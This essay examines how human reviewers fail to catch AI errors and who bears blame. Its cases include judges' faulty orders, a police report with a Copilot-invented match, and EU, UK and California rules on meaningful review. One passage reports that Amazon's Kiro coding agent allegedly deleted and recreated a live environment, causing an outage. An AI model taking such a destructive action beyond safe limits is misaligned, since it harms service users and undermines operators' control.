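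The judges explained the errors differently. Wingate first called the problems "clerical errors", and later defended the phrase by saying that his staff had posted the draft too early. Neals wrote that his decision "was released in error – human error", and that the intern had acted without authorisation or disclosure. Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) reports that he blamed the intern's use of AI and banned the tools from research and drafting.

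That ban offers limited protection, because his chambers already had a policy against AI when the intern used ChatGPT. A judge can't enforce a ban without a way to detect violations, but checking the citations would catch the errors whether or not he knew where they came from.

Wingate's office had no AI rules at the time. It now requires an independent review of every draft opinion and a printed copy of each case the draft cites, according to Broadband Breakfast's *As Judges Admit AI Drafted Faulty Orders, Sen. Grassley Demands Oversight*. The printing rule is a good defence against invented cases, since nobody can print a case that doesn't exist. But the errors reported in Wingate's order were in the text of a law and the names of the parties, so catching them would have depended on the independent reviewer.

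### A football match that never took place

The best-documented case involves West Midlands Police. On 16 October 2025, Birmingham's Safety Advisory Group, which advises the city council on safety at sports grounds, followed the police's recommendation and decided that supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv should get no tickets for a match at Aston Villa. After widespread criticism, the group met again on 24 October to consider the matter afresh, using a written police report.

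The report described a match that never took place, against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, as Maccabi's most recent in the UK. A member of the force called the claim "an AI hallucination" and told inspectors that it came from a search using Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant.

#### Who could have caught it

Checking a fixture list would have exposed the invented match within a minute or two and required no training in policing. The report should also have gone through the force's intelligence staff. Sir Andy Cooke, then chief inspector of constabulary, the official who inspects police forces in England and Wales, found in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) that some of its contents had bypassed them. He also found that the commander responsible for intelligence on the real match had no part in preparing the report. The force still approved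 it at the most senior level.

Cooke lists eight inaccuracies, some of which contradicted material the force already had. For example, the report said that Maccabi supporters threw "innocent members of the public into the river" when their club played in Amsterdam in 2024. Dutch police told Cooke that one Maccabi supporter had ended up in a canal, apparently thrown in by members of a pro-Palestinian group. Official Dutch reports, which the force had assessed, confirm this. The report also said that 5,000 officers had been on duty, although the force's notes of a briefing by Dutch police gave about 2,000. A reviewer could have caught these errors by rereading the reports and notes, which takes longer than looking up a match but needs no rare expertise.

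The advisory group's members were the last people who could have questioned the report. They had the authority to ask for more evidence, and their chair did ask for "robust" information. In *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), the Home Affairs Committee of MPs criticises the group for accepting the police's recommendation on so little evidence that the group had to ask for more justification afterwards. The committee points out that the events in Amsterdam were on the public record.

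The MPs also concluded that such groups are not equipped to challenge police evidence when a safety decision has wider political consequences. A member could easily have looked up the West Ham match, but would have had trouble testing the confidential intelligence in the same report about threats in Birmingham.

#### How much the AI mattered

The invented match first appeared eight days after the original ban, so it did not cause the ban. Other AI-generated material may have contributed to it. The Home Affairs Committee saw confidential evidence that some of the police's main claims about Amsterdam came from Copilot. It also reports that a letter the police sent the group on 10 October included some information from an AI search.

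Cooke puts more weight on confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence that fits what one already believes. Once officers saw Maccabi supporters as unusually dangerous, they were less likely to question a false claim that supported this view. The same bias also explains the errors that didn't come from AI. The then chief constable, Craig Guildford, admitted that the figure of 5,000 officers was a "professional assumption". Barring AI would have kept out the invented match but not that figure.

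Guildford also gave MPs the wrong explanation for the match. On 1 December he attributed it to "social media scraping" and denied that it came from an AI search. On 6 January he said that the force did not use AI and that the claim came from a Google search. He corrected this in a letter six days later. The committee found that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that nobody had told him about it before he gave this evidence. It concluded that he had not intentionally misled MPs, but it criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity", since MPs had asked him about AI five weeks earlier.

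#### Who faces blame, and what changed

Guildford retired in January 2026. In August the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC) announced that it was investigating him, a senior officer and a staff member for possible gross misconduct, and two other officers for possible misconduct. The staff member allegedly got inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The senior officer allegedly failed to ensure that the report was accurate, and Guildford may have failed to ensure that it received enough scrutiny. The IOPC has yet to decide whether anyone has a case to answer.

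The investigation covers people at several levels, from the person who ran the searches to the head of the force. It is also meant to establish "what checks were in place", according to the IOPC's director general, quoted in The Independent's *Retired chief constable referred to watchdog over Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban*. This matters for the staff member, who may have expected the intelligence team to check the material.

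The force has since barred AI from similar intelligence work. Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026) describes the inspectorate's later recommendations. Chief constables would have to set up quality checks for intelligence and risk assessments produced with AI, and members of safety advisory groups should declare when they have used it. New guidance for these groups should also require human verification of all AI-generated material. That requirement would have helped here only if someone had disclosed the use of Copilot.

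### An outage with two explanations

An AI tool that acts on a live computer system may do harm before anyone can respond. In mid-December 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, had a 13-hour interruption to one of its services in China. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers had let an AI coding tool called Kiro make changes, and that the tool's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment".

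Amazon denies that AI caused the outage. In a statement to CRN (*AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*), a spokesperson blamed "user error", specifically "misconfigured access controls", the settings that determine what a person or program may change. The company also called it a "coincidence that AI tools were involved", saying the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. Gizmodo replies that a person could have made the same error, but an AI agent made this one.

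The two accounts could both be true. Kiro could have deleted the environment, as the Financial Times reports, because somebody had given it or its user too much access, as Amazon says. Tighter permissions or a safer action by Kiro would alone have prevented the outage, so "user error" describes only one of the causes. Gizmodo also reports that Amazon had pressed its engineers to use Kiro instead of outside tools, which matters for deciding who should be held accountable.

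It is unclear whether anyone neglected a check. If Kiro displayed its plan and waited for approval, an engineer could have read the word "delete" in seconds. But engineers sometimes delete and rebuild an environment safely, so she would have needed to know the system to judge whether this deletion was safe. If Kiro acted without waiting, nobody had a chance to check the plan, and the relevant mistake was the earlier decision about access. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* says that Amazon wrote an internal report but never published it, and that the company has since added "numerous safeguards".

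A company could require a senior engineer to approve each AI-assisted change. Senior engineers would bring more knowledge of the system and may find it easier to refuse a change, but their time is scarce. At the software company described earlier, changes were already growing faster than the number of reviewers, and this rule would widen the gap. Denying the tool permission to delete live systems needs no reviewer's attention and also protects against human mistakes.

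### Neglected, bypassed and impossible checks

What a reviewer needed in order to find an error varied a great deal, even within a single document.

| Error | How a reviewer could find it | Knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|
| Invented book or court case (Deloitte, *Ayinde*) | Search a library catalogue or case database | Almost none |
| Invented football match (West Midlands) | Search a list of fixtures | None |
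| Invented text of a state law (Wingate's order) | Compare it with the published law | Almost none |
| False claims about Amsterdam (West Midlands) | Read the official Dutch reports | Little, but more time |
| Plan to delete a live system (Amazon) | Read the plan before it runs, if the tool shows it | How that system works |
| Faulty analysis of software (possible in any report like Deloitte's) | Repeat much of the analysis | Law, policy and software |

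Any careful reader could have caught the errors in the first three rows. Most of these cases involved qualified people who could have found the error but apparently didn't look, and the *Ayinde* citations are the clearest example. The theory and experiments described earlier would instead suggest trouble where reviewers lack expertise.

In two cases, the document bypassed an existing review. Wingate's draft reached the public before his lawyers had finished reviewing it, and parts of the police report never went through the intelligence team. An organisation could address this by setting up its software so that nobody can publish a document until the reviewer has approved it. Telling reviewers to concentrate harder would not help, because they did not get the chance to complete their review.

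Hidden use of AI made checking less likely in several cases. The intern in New Jersey didn't disclose it, the first version of Deloitte's report didn't mention it, and the chief constable learned of it only after denying that AI had been used. A judge who receives an exact citation from an assistant may reasonably assume the assistant has read the case, but if she knows a chatbot supplied it, she has a reason to look it up. Strict bans could make this problem worse by encouraging staff to hide their use of AI.

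Some AI output is difficult or impossible for the assigned reviewer to check. An official at the Australian department could look up a book but might not be able to judge an analysis of software, and members of the Birmingham group could look up a match but not confidential intelligence. None of these inquiries established that an AI had made an expert-level mistake that the reviewer couldn't have recognised. Such mistakes may be rare, but they are also hard to expose.

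### Why the record is skewed

An invented citation is unusually easy to prove, because anyone can search for the case and find nothing, which leaves the organisation with no defence. If an AI gives a plausible but mistaken reading of a real judgment, experts may disagree about whether it is wrong, and a journalist cannot settle the question with a search. Published cases therefore probably overstate the share of errors that a careful reader could catch without subject expertise.

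Errors that reviewers catch don't become public scandals. Suppose one law firm's reviewers catch 990 of 1,000 invented citations, while another firm's catch none of 10. Each firm sends 10 false citations to court, so their public records look the same. The first firm could show that its reviewers are better only by keeping a record of what they caught.

People who describe a failure often stand to gain or lose from the description. Deloitte wanted to defend its findings, and the department had relied on them. The judges were explaining their own rulings to the chairman of a Senate committee. Amazon sells Kiro, while the Financial Times relied on unnamed people whose motives readers can't assess. Charlotin has a small commercial interest because he offers a tool for detecting false citations, but the rulings he collects are public.

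First explanations deserve particular caution. The solicitors in *Ayinde* described "cosmetic errors", Wingate referred to "clerical errors" and West Midlands Police blamed "social media scraping". After a court, a senator or an inspector pressed for more, each problem turned out to be more serious than first described. Cooke's findings are among the more reliable because his team interviewed 20 people and received about 200 documents. Even so, he could not establish exactly what Dutch police had told the force at a crucial meeting, because the officer who attended had thrown away his handwritten notes.

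## What the law counts as meaningful review

A law firm that files invented citations is not excused because a person signed the document. In data protection law, however, a person's involvement can change which rules apply. The EU and the UK have special rules for significant decisions that software makes without meaningful human involvement, so courts and regulators have had to work out how much a reviewer must do for their involvement to count as meaningful.

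### The incentive to call a system decision support

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone a benefit or a loan can qualify. The text, which Fieldfisher's *Article 22* reproduces in its former UK version, allows exceptions where the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person put their case to a human and contest the decision.

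LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's councils, explains that human review has two legal functions. It helps determine whether a decision is solely automated, and data protection law also requires it. If a benefits agency lets software refuse claims by itself, it needs safeguards for claimants and a law that authorises the practice. If it instead has an officer sign each refusal and calls the software "decision support", it can argue that Article 22 doesn't apply. The agency spends less on review if the officer signs quickly, and it has little reason to find out how many errors she misses.

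Employers have used this label for recruitment software, although Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* reports that the UK regulator often found no meaningful human involvement. The label does not remove every legal duty. LOTI notes that many decisions outside Article 22 still require human review and transparency under wider data protection law or the rules for public bodies.

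An organisation can also make this mistake in good faith, by looking for human involvement in the wrong decision. ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026), the UK regulator's draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), gives the example of a hospital whose software sorts incoming patients by urgency. A doctor may later examine every patient, but if nobody meaningfully reviews the order in which patients are seen, that order is an automated decision. The UK model that selects benefit claims for review raises the same issue.

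### Authority, competence and the European courts

Article 22 doesn't define human involvement, but the EU's data protection regulators explained what it requires in guidelines they revised in 2018. Oversight must be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The regulators also warn organisations against fabricating human involvement to avoid the rules.

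The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) added a practical test in 2019, when the GDPR still applied there. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), reviewers must be confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding the system. Organisations should also check for reviewers who routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its outputs, because their decisions may count as solely automated. Fear of being penalised helps explain why Polish job-centre clerks almost never changed a profile, but few other legal tests mention this fear.

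#### A score that decides in advance

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) examined the decision-support argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores how likely people are to repay their debts, but a bank decides whether to lend. On a narrow reading of Article 22, SCHUFA makes no decision about the applicant, and the bank's decision may involve a person.

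The court rejected that reading. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision where a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract, according to PayTechLaw's *ECJ on data processing practices of credit agencies*. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's reasons: treating the score as mere preparation would create a "risk of circumventing" Article 22, and a low score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

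The ruling makes the label less useful, because what matters is how much the score affects the outcome in practice. But the court gave no figure for how strong that influence must be. The evidence it cited was in effect a low override rate, which can't by itself show that people deferred to the system. The case also involved a score that one organisation passed to another. Extending the ruling to an officer and a draft within one agency is reasonable, but the court did not have to address that situation.

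#### A review team that left no evidence

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal dealt directly with human review in April 2023, in a case brought by drivers who lost income because Uber had deactivated their accounts for alleged fraud. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that Uber claimed its risk team in Kraków investigated each case by hand after receiving a signal of possible fraud. According to BDK Advokati, a law firm, the process Uber described involved two members of the team.

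The court found that Uber had not shown this check to be "much more than a purely symbolic act", in the translation quoted by Fountain Court, a set of barristers' chambers, even though it looks strong on paper, with specialist staff and a second opinion. The lower court had accepted Uber's account. The appeal court took into account that nobody had spoken to the drivers, and that there were no examples or figures for cases in which the risk team had contacted a driver after a temporary block and then decided the outcome based on the conversation. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) records a penalty of €584,000 that October for failing to comply with the ruling.

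The ruling shows that an organisation may have to prove that its reviewers actually reviewed decisions, not just describe their job. It doesn't establish how well they must review them. Uber lost because it lacked evidence of real review, so the court didn't need to consider a team that demonstrably investigated each case but usually got it wrong.

A much larger penalty against Uber in 2026 doesn't settle that either. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* says that the Dutch regulator acted on complaints from 171 French drivers about events between 2018 and 2022. Uber's systems deactivated accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings. *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French regulator CNIL, attributes the finding to a "complete absence of human intervention", so the case was not about poor review.

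Uber has appealed. The company denies ever having automated permanent deactivations and says it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021, according to *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966m for automating driver suspensions*, a Reuters report reprinted by Formosa Deportiva. The fine was almost 2 per cent of Uber's worldwide turnover for 2025, according to Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026). A penalty of that size gives other companies a strong reason to add a human reviewer, but a weaker reason to make sure the reviewer catches errors.

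The Dutch regulator's draft guidance from March 2025 goes a little further, requiring reviewers to have genuine authority to overrule the system and to use that authority when a case warrants it, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*. To know whether reviewers meet the second requirement, an organisation would have to find out which cases warranted an override.

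### The UK's looser rules and longer checklist

The UK replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Organisations may now automate most significant decisions if they tell the people affected and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Stricter conditions apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

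The new rules reduce but don't eliminate a company's incentive to pretend that a person makes the decisions. The company no longer faces a general ban on automated decisions, but it must still provide safeguards unless its human review counts as meaningful.

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025) now defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this definition must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person. Article 22D also lets a minister specify by regulation, with Parliament's approval, what does or doesn't count as meaningful, so a future government could raise or lower the standard. A parallel provision for law enforcement, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), uses the same definition but covers only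 decisions with adverse effects.

#### What the regulator expects of reviewers

The ICO (since 30 September 2026 the Information Commission) published draft guidance on these articles on 31 March 2026. Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code Of* reports that the consultation closed on 29 May and that the regulator planned to issue the final version that summer. It appears not to have done so by early autumn, so the wording may still change. A statutory code of practice, which courts will have to take into account, should follow in 2027.

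ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the relevant chapter of the draft, is more detailed than the European guidelines.

- **Understanding.** Reviewers should have suitable training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks, and should take into account the data and factors behind the decision.
- **Time.** Review must come before the organisation applies the decision, while a person can still change it. The draft sets no minimum time for each case.
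- **Authority.** Reviewers need the discretion and authority to alter the decision, as well as the practical ability to influence it.
- **Records.** The organisation should record how the person took part.

Reviewers should meet these criteria every time they make a decision about a person. Checking occasional samples isn't enough, because the other decisions would have no human involvement. Designing the system or only entering the data doesn't count either. Under this approach, an officer who fills in a questionnaire for a risk-scoring system such as VioGén would also have to be able to change the resulting score.

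The requirement to review every case means that if an agency sent its officer only the 1,000 drafts marked as doubtful, as in the theory section, the other 9,000 decisions would be solely automated and would need the statutory safeguards. Sending her all 10,000 would avoid this but could produce more wrong decisions.

The draft's criteria cover a reviewer's understanding of a system's logic and limitations. They don't expressly require subject expertise, although an officer can hardly weigh the relevant factors in a claim without knowing which ones the law makes relevant. The ICO recognises that profiling can be so complex that reviewers have difficulty explaining or challenging the result, so it expects organisations to assess profiling critically.

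In one of the ICO's examples, an automated clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a human resources manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. The ICO treats this as meaningful involvement, which shows how little review can be enough. But if the clock runs ten minutes fast, the manager could study its data carefully and still warn an employee who was on time. To catch the error, she would need information from outside the system, such as the employee's own account.

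### The EU AI Act splits the work in two

Article 22 of the GDPR applies only when human involvement is missing or inadequate, whereas the AI Act requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, and many recruitment tools. National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making* points out that a system may be high-risk even when a human formally makes the final decision, so calling it decision support does not by itself exempt it from the Act.

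Unless a listed system profiles people, Article 6 exempts it if it doesn't materially influence decisions, for instance because it performs only a narrow preparatory task. To claim this exemption, a provider might describe a tool that drafts refusals as one that only organises the file.

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Reviewers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, and disregard, override or reverse it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, a term the Act itself uses. For most uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

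Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the support they need. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. In the benefits officer's case, the company that built the drafting tool must make the tool's weaknesses visible, and the agency must choose someone able to act on them.

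This division fits the theory better than a rule about authority alone, because even a competent officer can't find an error if the display doesn't show the evidence. But awareness of automation bias is a modest goal, since even the trained physicians in the Pakistani trial scored lower when they were given wrong advice.

Article 4 covers training more broadly. The version that took effect in February 2025 requires providers and deployers to do their best to ensure that staff who work with AI systems have enough "AI literacy", taking account of their knowledge and the people affected. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing this with a duty on itself and national governments to encourage such training. The proposal was part of the Omnibus, a package of amendments that became law in July 2026. Whether Article 4 still binds organisations directly depends on the wording finally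 adopted. This matters most for systems that are not high-risk, because Article 26 separately requires trained reviewers for high-risk systems.

The Omnibus also delayed the high-risk duties. They apply from 2 December 2027, instead of August 2026, to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including benefits and recruitment. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Until the duties apply, nobody will know how strictly regulators interpret "effectively" in Article 14.

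### California's definition

California's privacy regulator has adopted rules on automated decision-making technology that define human involvement more precisely than the GDPR does. They cover businesses that use the technology for significant decisions in areas such as lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. Businesses already using it this way must comply by 1 January 2027. The rules would cover a lender with a checkpoint similar to the benefits officer's, but not the officer, because they don't apply to government agencies.

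Human review counts as meaningful if the reviewer meets three conditions. She must know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision. She must review and analyse the output along with any other information relevant to making or changing the decision. She must have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. A loan officer who sees a score but not the application would fail the second condition, even if her manager let her overrule the score.

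A system that meets these conditions falls outside the rules, which cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. An earlier draft also covered technology that substantially facilitated human decision-making. By dropping that wording, the regulator gave businesses more reason to describe their systems as support for a human decision.

### The regimes compared

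| | EU: GDPR Article 22 and guidelines | UK: Article 22A and draft guidance | EU: AI Act, high-risk systems | California: privacy regulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Expertise** | Competence to change the decision | Training and qualifications to understand the system | Necessary competence and training | Knowing how to interpret and use the output |
| **Information** | All relevant data | Data and factors behind the decision | Output that reviewers can interpret, and knowledge of the system's limits | The output and other relevant information |
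| **Time** | No minimum | No minimum, but review must come before the decision applies | No minimum, though "necessary support" could include time | No minimum |
| **Authority** | To change the decision | To alter the decision, with discretion | To disregard, override or reverse the output | To make or change the decision |
| **Proof that review works** | Evidence that review is real, after the Uber ruling | A record of the person's involvement | Effective oversight, with no required detection rate | No required detection rate |

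The regimes agree most on authority, which is also the easiest requirement to put in a job description. None of the regimes sets a minimum time for a review, but time could still matter as evidence. If an agency's records show that an officer signed 400 drafts in an eight-hour day, an average of 72 seconds each, a regulator could reasonably doubt that she considered all the relevant data in an 80-page file.

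### An officer who misses four errors in five

Suppose an officer has completed the agency's training, can override any draft, opens every file and records her reasons, but still performs no better than the hurried officer in the theory section. That officer caught one error in five, and the officer's review of 10,000 drafts raised the number of wrong decisions from 500 to 875.

Her review would probably count as meaningful involvement under both the GDPR and the UK draft. She has training and authority, she looks at the data before the decision takes effect, and her work leaves a record. The agency could produce the examples and figures that were missing in Uber's case, since she changed 575 of the 10,000 drafts. A lender with a similar reviewer would probably satisfy California's definition too.

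A claimant's lawyer could reply that a reviewer who misses four out of five errors isn't competent to change decisions. This is a plausible reading of the European guidelines, but the lawyer would need to know the reviewer's detection rate. None of these rules expressly requires the agency to measure that rate, and the lawyer could not work it out from the agency's ordinary records.

The figures from the theory section show how misleading those records can be.

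| Reviewer (10,000 drafts) | Wrong before review | Override rate | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 20% of errors, overturns 5% of correct drafts | 500 | 5.75% | 875 |
| Catches 80% of errors, overturns 2% of correct drafts | 500 | 5.9% | 290 |
| Has a more accurate system and overturns only on strong evidence | 100 | 0.56% | 68 |

A court could hardly tell the first two officers apart by their override rates, although one adds 375 wrong decisions and the other prevents 210. The third officer would attract the most suspicion because she agrees with the system more than 99 times in 100, much as the Polish clerks did, yet her review reduces errors by about a third. She could defend herself under the ICO's 2019 test, which covered reviewers who both routinely agreed with the system and failed to show genuine assessment. She would need good notes on the drafts she approved as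 well as on those she changed.

The best argument against the first officer comes from the AI Act. Under Article 14, the aim of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks, and a regulator could use results from planted errors to argue that a check is not effective if it adds wrong decisions. The agency might answer that it had met Article 26 by appointing a trained person with the authority to intervene. The provider could say that it had designed a suitable system and the agency had staffed it badly. No regulator can test these arguments against a benefits agency under the high-risk rules before December 2027.

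A review that passes the legal test can also leave claimants worse off. If a human review of a benefits decision counts as meaningful in the UK, claimants lose the specific right to ask for a person to look again, which they would have if the review didn't count or the agency openly automated the decision. They may still have an ordinary benefits appeal.

Even this officer could do some good in that role, because contested decisions are probably wrong more often. Suppose 1,000 claimants contest their decisions and 300 of the decisions are wrong. At the same rates as before, she would correct 60 wrong decisions and change 35 right ones to wrong, for a net gain of 25. But 240 of the 300 errors would remain, and the review wouldn't help claimants who didn't know they could object.

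## Who should answer when a check fails

An officer who misses four out of five errors may pass every legal test for meaningful review, but somebody still owes an explanation to the claimants who lost their benefits because of what she missed. The quickest explanation is user error. The officer had the file, could have rejected the draft, and signed it. Amazon gave a similar explanation for its outage. Such an explanation identifies the last person who could have stopped the error, but leaves open whether she had a fair chance to stop it and who decided how much of a chance she got.

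### Active failures and latent conditions

In *Achieving a safe culture* (1998), James Reason, a psychologist who studied industrial accidents, distinguishes two ways an organisation's defences fail. Active failures are errors and rule violations by people who work directly with a system, such as pilots and control-room staff. Latent conditions are weaknesses that designers, builders, managers and maintainers create earlier because they don't foresee every situation. An active failure usually leaves a brief gap, while a latent condition can lie dormant for years until an audit or accident exposes it. Reason compares the layers of defence to slices of Swiss cheese, and an accident happens when the holes in all the slices briefly line up.

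The benefits officer's signature on a wrongful refusal is an active failure. The latent conditions might include a drafting tool that omits doctors' letters, a quota that allows four minutes per file, and a decision to assign officers who never learned the rules on resigning for medical reasons. If the agency dismisses the officer, her replacement will work under the same conditions.

An investigator who looks back far enough will find latent conditions behind almost any mistake, so the idea could excuse everyone. Reason accepts that nobody can know every weakness in a complex system, but he thinks the important difference between organisations is what they do about the ones they know of. Shortly before Barings Bank collapsed, its London managers noticed that tens of millions of pounds were unaccounted for in the Singapore office, but they always had something more urgent to deal with. An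 agency that learned in a trial that its officers missed most errors, and launched anyway, would be in a similar position. A fair standard would also cover what the agency could easily have found out, so that it couldn't escape responsibility by never running the trial.

### The substitution test

Safety investigators use the substitution test to decide whether an individual deserves blame. In a guide from Vietnam Airlines, the individual's peers judge whether someone else, equally motivated, competent and qualified, could have made the same error in similar circumstances. If so, the individual is probably blameless. If not, the investigator checks for causes in the system, such as insufficient training, before considering negligence.

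Suppose the officer knows benefits law and has 15 minutes for a file. The draft decision is to refuse a claimant who resigned on medical advice. A doctor's letter is on the list of documents, but the officer signs without opening the letter. Most colleagues with her training and time would have read it and recognised its importance. She fails the test, and the error is largely hers unless something else explains the lapse.

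Now suppose the officer has no legal training. She reads the letter carefully and signs, because she doesn't know that medical advice can be a good reason to resign. Other officers with the same training would probably do the same, so she passes the test. The next question is whether whoever gave her the job should answer for the failed check. An officer who knows the law but has only four minutes might pass too, because most experts would not reach page 61 of the file in that time.

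The result depends on whom the officer is compared with. If the agency compared the untrained officer with a benefits lawyer, the officer would fail, and the agency would be blaming her for lacking knowledge it never required. The words "equally competent and qualified" rule out that comparison.

Peers who know how a case ended may also judge too harshly. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin as saying that even jurors can see an abnormality on a scan once somebody has pointed it out, and they find it hard to forgive a specialist who missed it. An agency could avoid this by adding a copy of the file to the ordinary queues of 20 similar officers without telling them. If 14 of them signed the refusal, the first officer's mistake would look typical, though with only 20 people, the true share of officers who would sign could be anywhere from about 48 to 85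 per cent. Experiments can also show whether a mistake is typical. In the mammogram study, many radiologists went wrong after a wrong suggestion, even among the most experienced.

A bad habit can also pass the test if everyone shares it. If most lawyers in a firm filed citations without looking them up, each could say that a colleague would have done the same. The test would correctly identify the firm's management as responsible, but it would be a poor reason to excuse the lawyers, who all knew how to check a citation and had time to do it. Even when the test clears a reviewer completely, the claimant still needs someone to correct the decision and pay for the harm.

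### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (M. C. Elish, 2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed for a failure they had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human operator of an automated system can absorb blame in the same way, but that this protects the technology instead of the person.

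One of her main cases is Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 that crashed in 2009 while flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. In normal operation, the aircraft's computers override any pilot action that would take it outside safe limits. Over the Atlantic, ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. The autopilot could not work without their readings, so control passed to the pilots, and the computers' usual protections switched off.

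One of the two junior pilots in the cockpit pulled the nose up. This slowed the aircraft until it stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. Pilots recover from a stall by pointing the nose down, but he kept pulling back. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing, and at one point one pushed forward while the other pulled back. When the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air became extreme, the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Each time a pilot lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning returned, so the right action set off the alarm. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board.

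Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but this aircraft still had the old ones. The junior pilots had spent most of their careers monitoring highly automated Airbuses, so they had little practice flying by hand. French investigators listed the crew's response, poor system feedback and poor training among the causes, but American news coverage focused on the pilots.

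Elish traces part of the problem to the way regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, the software has still met its standard, so only the pilot can have failed. Something similar could happen at a benefits agency whose contract requires drafts to be 90 per cent accurate. A wrongful refusal would fall within the permitted 10 per cent, and only the officer who signed it would have broken a rule.

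In May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal took a very different view of the crash, convicting Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter and calling them "solely and entirely responsible", according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026). A lower court had acquitted both in 2023, finding mistakes but no proof that these had caused the crash. The appeal judge said that the lower court had overlooked the chain of causes within which the pilots acted. Prosecutors argued that Airbus underestimated the fault and failed to tell airlines how pilots should handle it, and that Air France failed to train its crews, according to dpa-AFX's *French Court Rules Air France And Airbus Guilty In 2009 Plane Crash* (2026). Each company received the maximum fine of €225,000, and both plan to appeal.

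The ruling supports Elish's analysis of the accident, but it also shows that a crumple zone can be temporary. Elish writes about public blame, mostly in the United States, and leaves legal liability aside. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer. Operators had no way to tell that the machine had malfunctioned, and by the time the accidents became public, months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer. She concludes that crumple zones tend to form immediately after a highly publicised accident, before anyone has investigated.

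Her cases show that operators can take more than their share of the blame, and how this happens. She chose them to illustrate the idea, so they can't show how often it happens to people who review AI output. Her description fits the untrained benefits officer well, who has formal authority and little real control, but not the lawyers who filed invented cases, because they could have caught the errors in minutes.

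A person can neglect a checking task that was also badly designed, and an investigation that considers only one of these problems is incomplete. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety driver sat at the wheel. The software had misclassified the pedestrian, and the car's own automatic braking was off because Uber's system was in control. There were concerns that the driver had been looking at her phone or streaming a programme. Marc Green, a human-factors specialist, says the car had completed the same route 72 times without trouble, which makes a loss of attention almost inevitable. He criticises US accident investigators for naming the driver as the probable cause and Uber as a contributing factor.

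### Feeling responsible without having control

Whether reviewers feel responsible depends partly on how many choices they see. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, showed 274 people ten short videos from a simulated delivery drone. Each time the drone got into difficulty, participants had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. An AI system greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving some participants with six choices and others with four, two or one. In the last video, every action led to a crash, and participants then rated how responsible they were for it.

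People with a single choice felt less responsible than everyone else, and felt that they had contributed less to the crash and understood it less well. Those with two, four and six choices did not differ significantly. The number of choices did not affect how responsible participants thought the developer was. Faas and colleagues write in their abstract that it did not affect how responsible participants thought the AI was either, but their results include a difference between the groups with one choice and six.

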